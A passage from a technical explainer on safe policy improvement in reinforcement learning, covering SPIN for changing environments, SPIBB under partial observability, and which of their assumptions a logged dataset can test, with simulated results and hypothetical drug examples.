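4. Measure the uncertainty with the *wild bootstrap*. This keeps the fitted curve, randomly flips the signs of the errors around it, refits the curve, and repeats.
5. Deploy the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the baseline's.

The main assumption is that each policy's expected performance follows a curve of the chosen form, such as a sum of a few waves, with independent errors around it. This allows gradual trends and cycles but not sudden breaks, such as damage to a robot. The organisation's own actions must not cause the changes. If these conditions hold and every action is possible in every state, the intervals reach the stated confidence level as the number of episodes grows. The guarantee is approximate for any real log because the number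 of episodes is finite and because SPIN reuses test data in later tests.

A limit on how fast the environment itself can change would be less useful. If transition probabilities may shift by a total of 0.01 between episodes, with γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, a policy's value could change by up to 3.8 from one episode to the next, nearly a fifth of the highest possible value of 20.

Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with a similar method that assumes nothing changes, using a simulated recommender system in which users' interests vary with the seasons. The target for both methods was to be unsafe at most 5% of the time. The results are averages over 1,000 settings of each method.

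| Speed of change | SPIN, unsafe | SPIN, gain | No-change method, unsafe | No-change method, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.62 | 0.0% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.28 | 19.8% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.21 | 15.3% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.18 | 11.9% | 0.07 |

SPIN slightly exceeded its 5% limit at the higher speeds of change, but it was much safer than the method that assumes no change. That method failed most often when change was slow, because its intervals were narrow enough for bad candidates to pass. When change was fast, its estimates were so noisy that few candidates passed. SPIN's failure rate also stayed near 5% in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where performance need not follow the assumed curve.

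*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) extends the forecast from the average return to the whole distribution of returns. A user could then test whether very bad outcomes are likely to become more common, even if the average is stable.

### When the recorded state is incomplete

A patient's current test result may be normal because an infection is clearing or because it has not yet developed. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 90% among patients whose previous result was high, but lowers it from 40% to 10% among those whose previous result was low. Doctors remember the previous result and give the drug only if it was high. If half of 1,000 patients with a normal current result previously had a high one, 65% recover under the doctors' baseline policy.

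An analyst who uses only the current result sees 500 treated patients with 90% recovery and 500 untreated patients with 40%. Both counts are far above a threshold of 50, so SPIBB would give everyone the drug, and recovery would fall to 50%. The counts are misleading because all 500 treated rows come from the same kind of history. If the analyst counts rows by history instead, the log has none for the drug after a low result, so SPIBB copies the doctors in that case.

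Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023) generalise this solution in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent sees only an observation that depends on the hidden state. They represent the baseline as a controller that has a limited number of memory settings and updates its memory after each observation. They then treat each combination of memory setting and observation as a state and run SPIBB on the counts of these combinations.

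The guarantee assumes that limited memory is enough. Any long history must have the same expected rewards and next-step probabilities as some history of at most k observations. The baseline must also act only on the recorded history, so that there is no hidden confounding. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss relative to the baseline is then at most

(4V_max/(1−γ)) × √( (2/N_∧) ln(2MZA·2^Z/δ) ) − (estimated gain),

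where M is the number of memory settings, Z the number of possible observations and A the number of actions. The last exponent is Z, not MZ, because the next observation determines how the memory changes.

Longer memory makes the assumption more plausible but leaves less data for each memory setting. With Z possible observations, remembering k of them can require (Z+1)ᵏ memory settings. When Z = 5, going from k = 2 to k = 3 increases the number of combinations to count from 180 to 1,080.

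Simão and colleagues tested the method on three problems, with 500 logs per setting. In a maze where two observations are nearly enough, SPIBB was reliable even with a threshold of 5, apart from a loss in the worst 1% of runs. The other two problems do not satisfy the assumption for any k. In one, an agent must work out from unclear answers whether a user wants to keep a voicemail message. When both the baseline and the new policy used only the latest observation, SPIBB could do significantly worse than the baseline, and raising the threshold did not fix this. With enough data, SPIBB could still replace the baseline's random choices with fixed ones, losing randomness that can partly make up for missing memory. Letting the new policy remember one more observation, together with a high threshold, made improvement reliable.

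### What can the log itself reveal?

An analyst can check some of these assumptions, but each check covers only part of the problem.

| Assumption | What the log can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated baseline is accurate | Whether it predicts actions in held-out rows | Whether people acted on unrecorded information |
| Every needed action has support | Which actions are missing or rare, if the log has few distinct states | What the missing actions would achieve |
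| Outcomes vary gradually | How much they vary where the baseline took the action | Whether the same limit holds elsewhere |
| Performance follows a smooth trend | Whether the curve fits past episodes | Whether the trend will continue |
| The recorded state is sufficient | Whether earlier observations improve predictions | Whether an unrecorded variable matters |

A check can also fail for lack of variation. In the drug example, every treated patient had a high previous result, so the analyst cannot tell from the log whether that result changes the drug's effect. But the previous result does predict who gets the drug, which should prompt the analyst to include that result in the analysis.

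No test on the log alone can rule out hidden confounding, because different explanations can produce exactly the same data. The 2,000 patients in the severity example could equally have come from a hospital that assigned the treatment by coin toss, where the treatment actually lowered recovery from 70% to 50%. Randomising a small number of new decisions would distinguish the two explanations. If a coin toss decided the treatment of another 400 patients, the treated half should do about 10 points better if severity confounded the log, and 20 points worse if the treatment is harmful. These predictions are 30 points apart, or about six standard errors.
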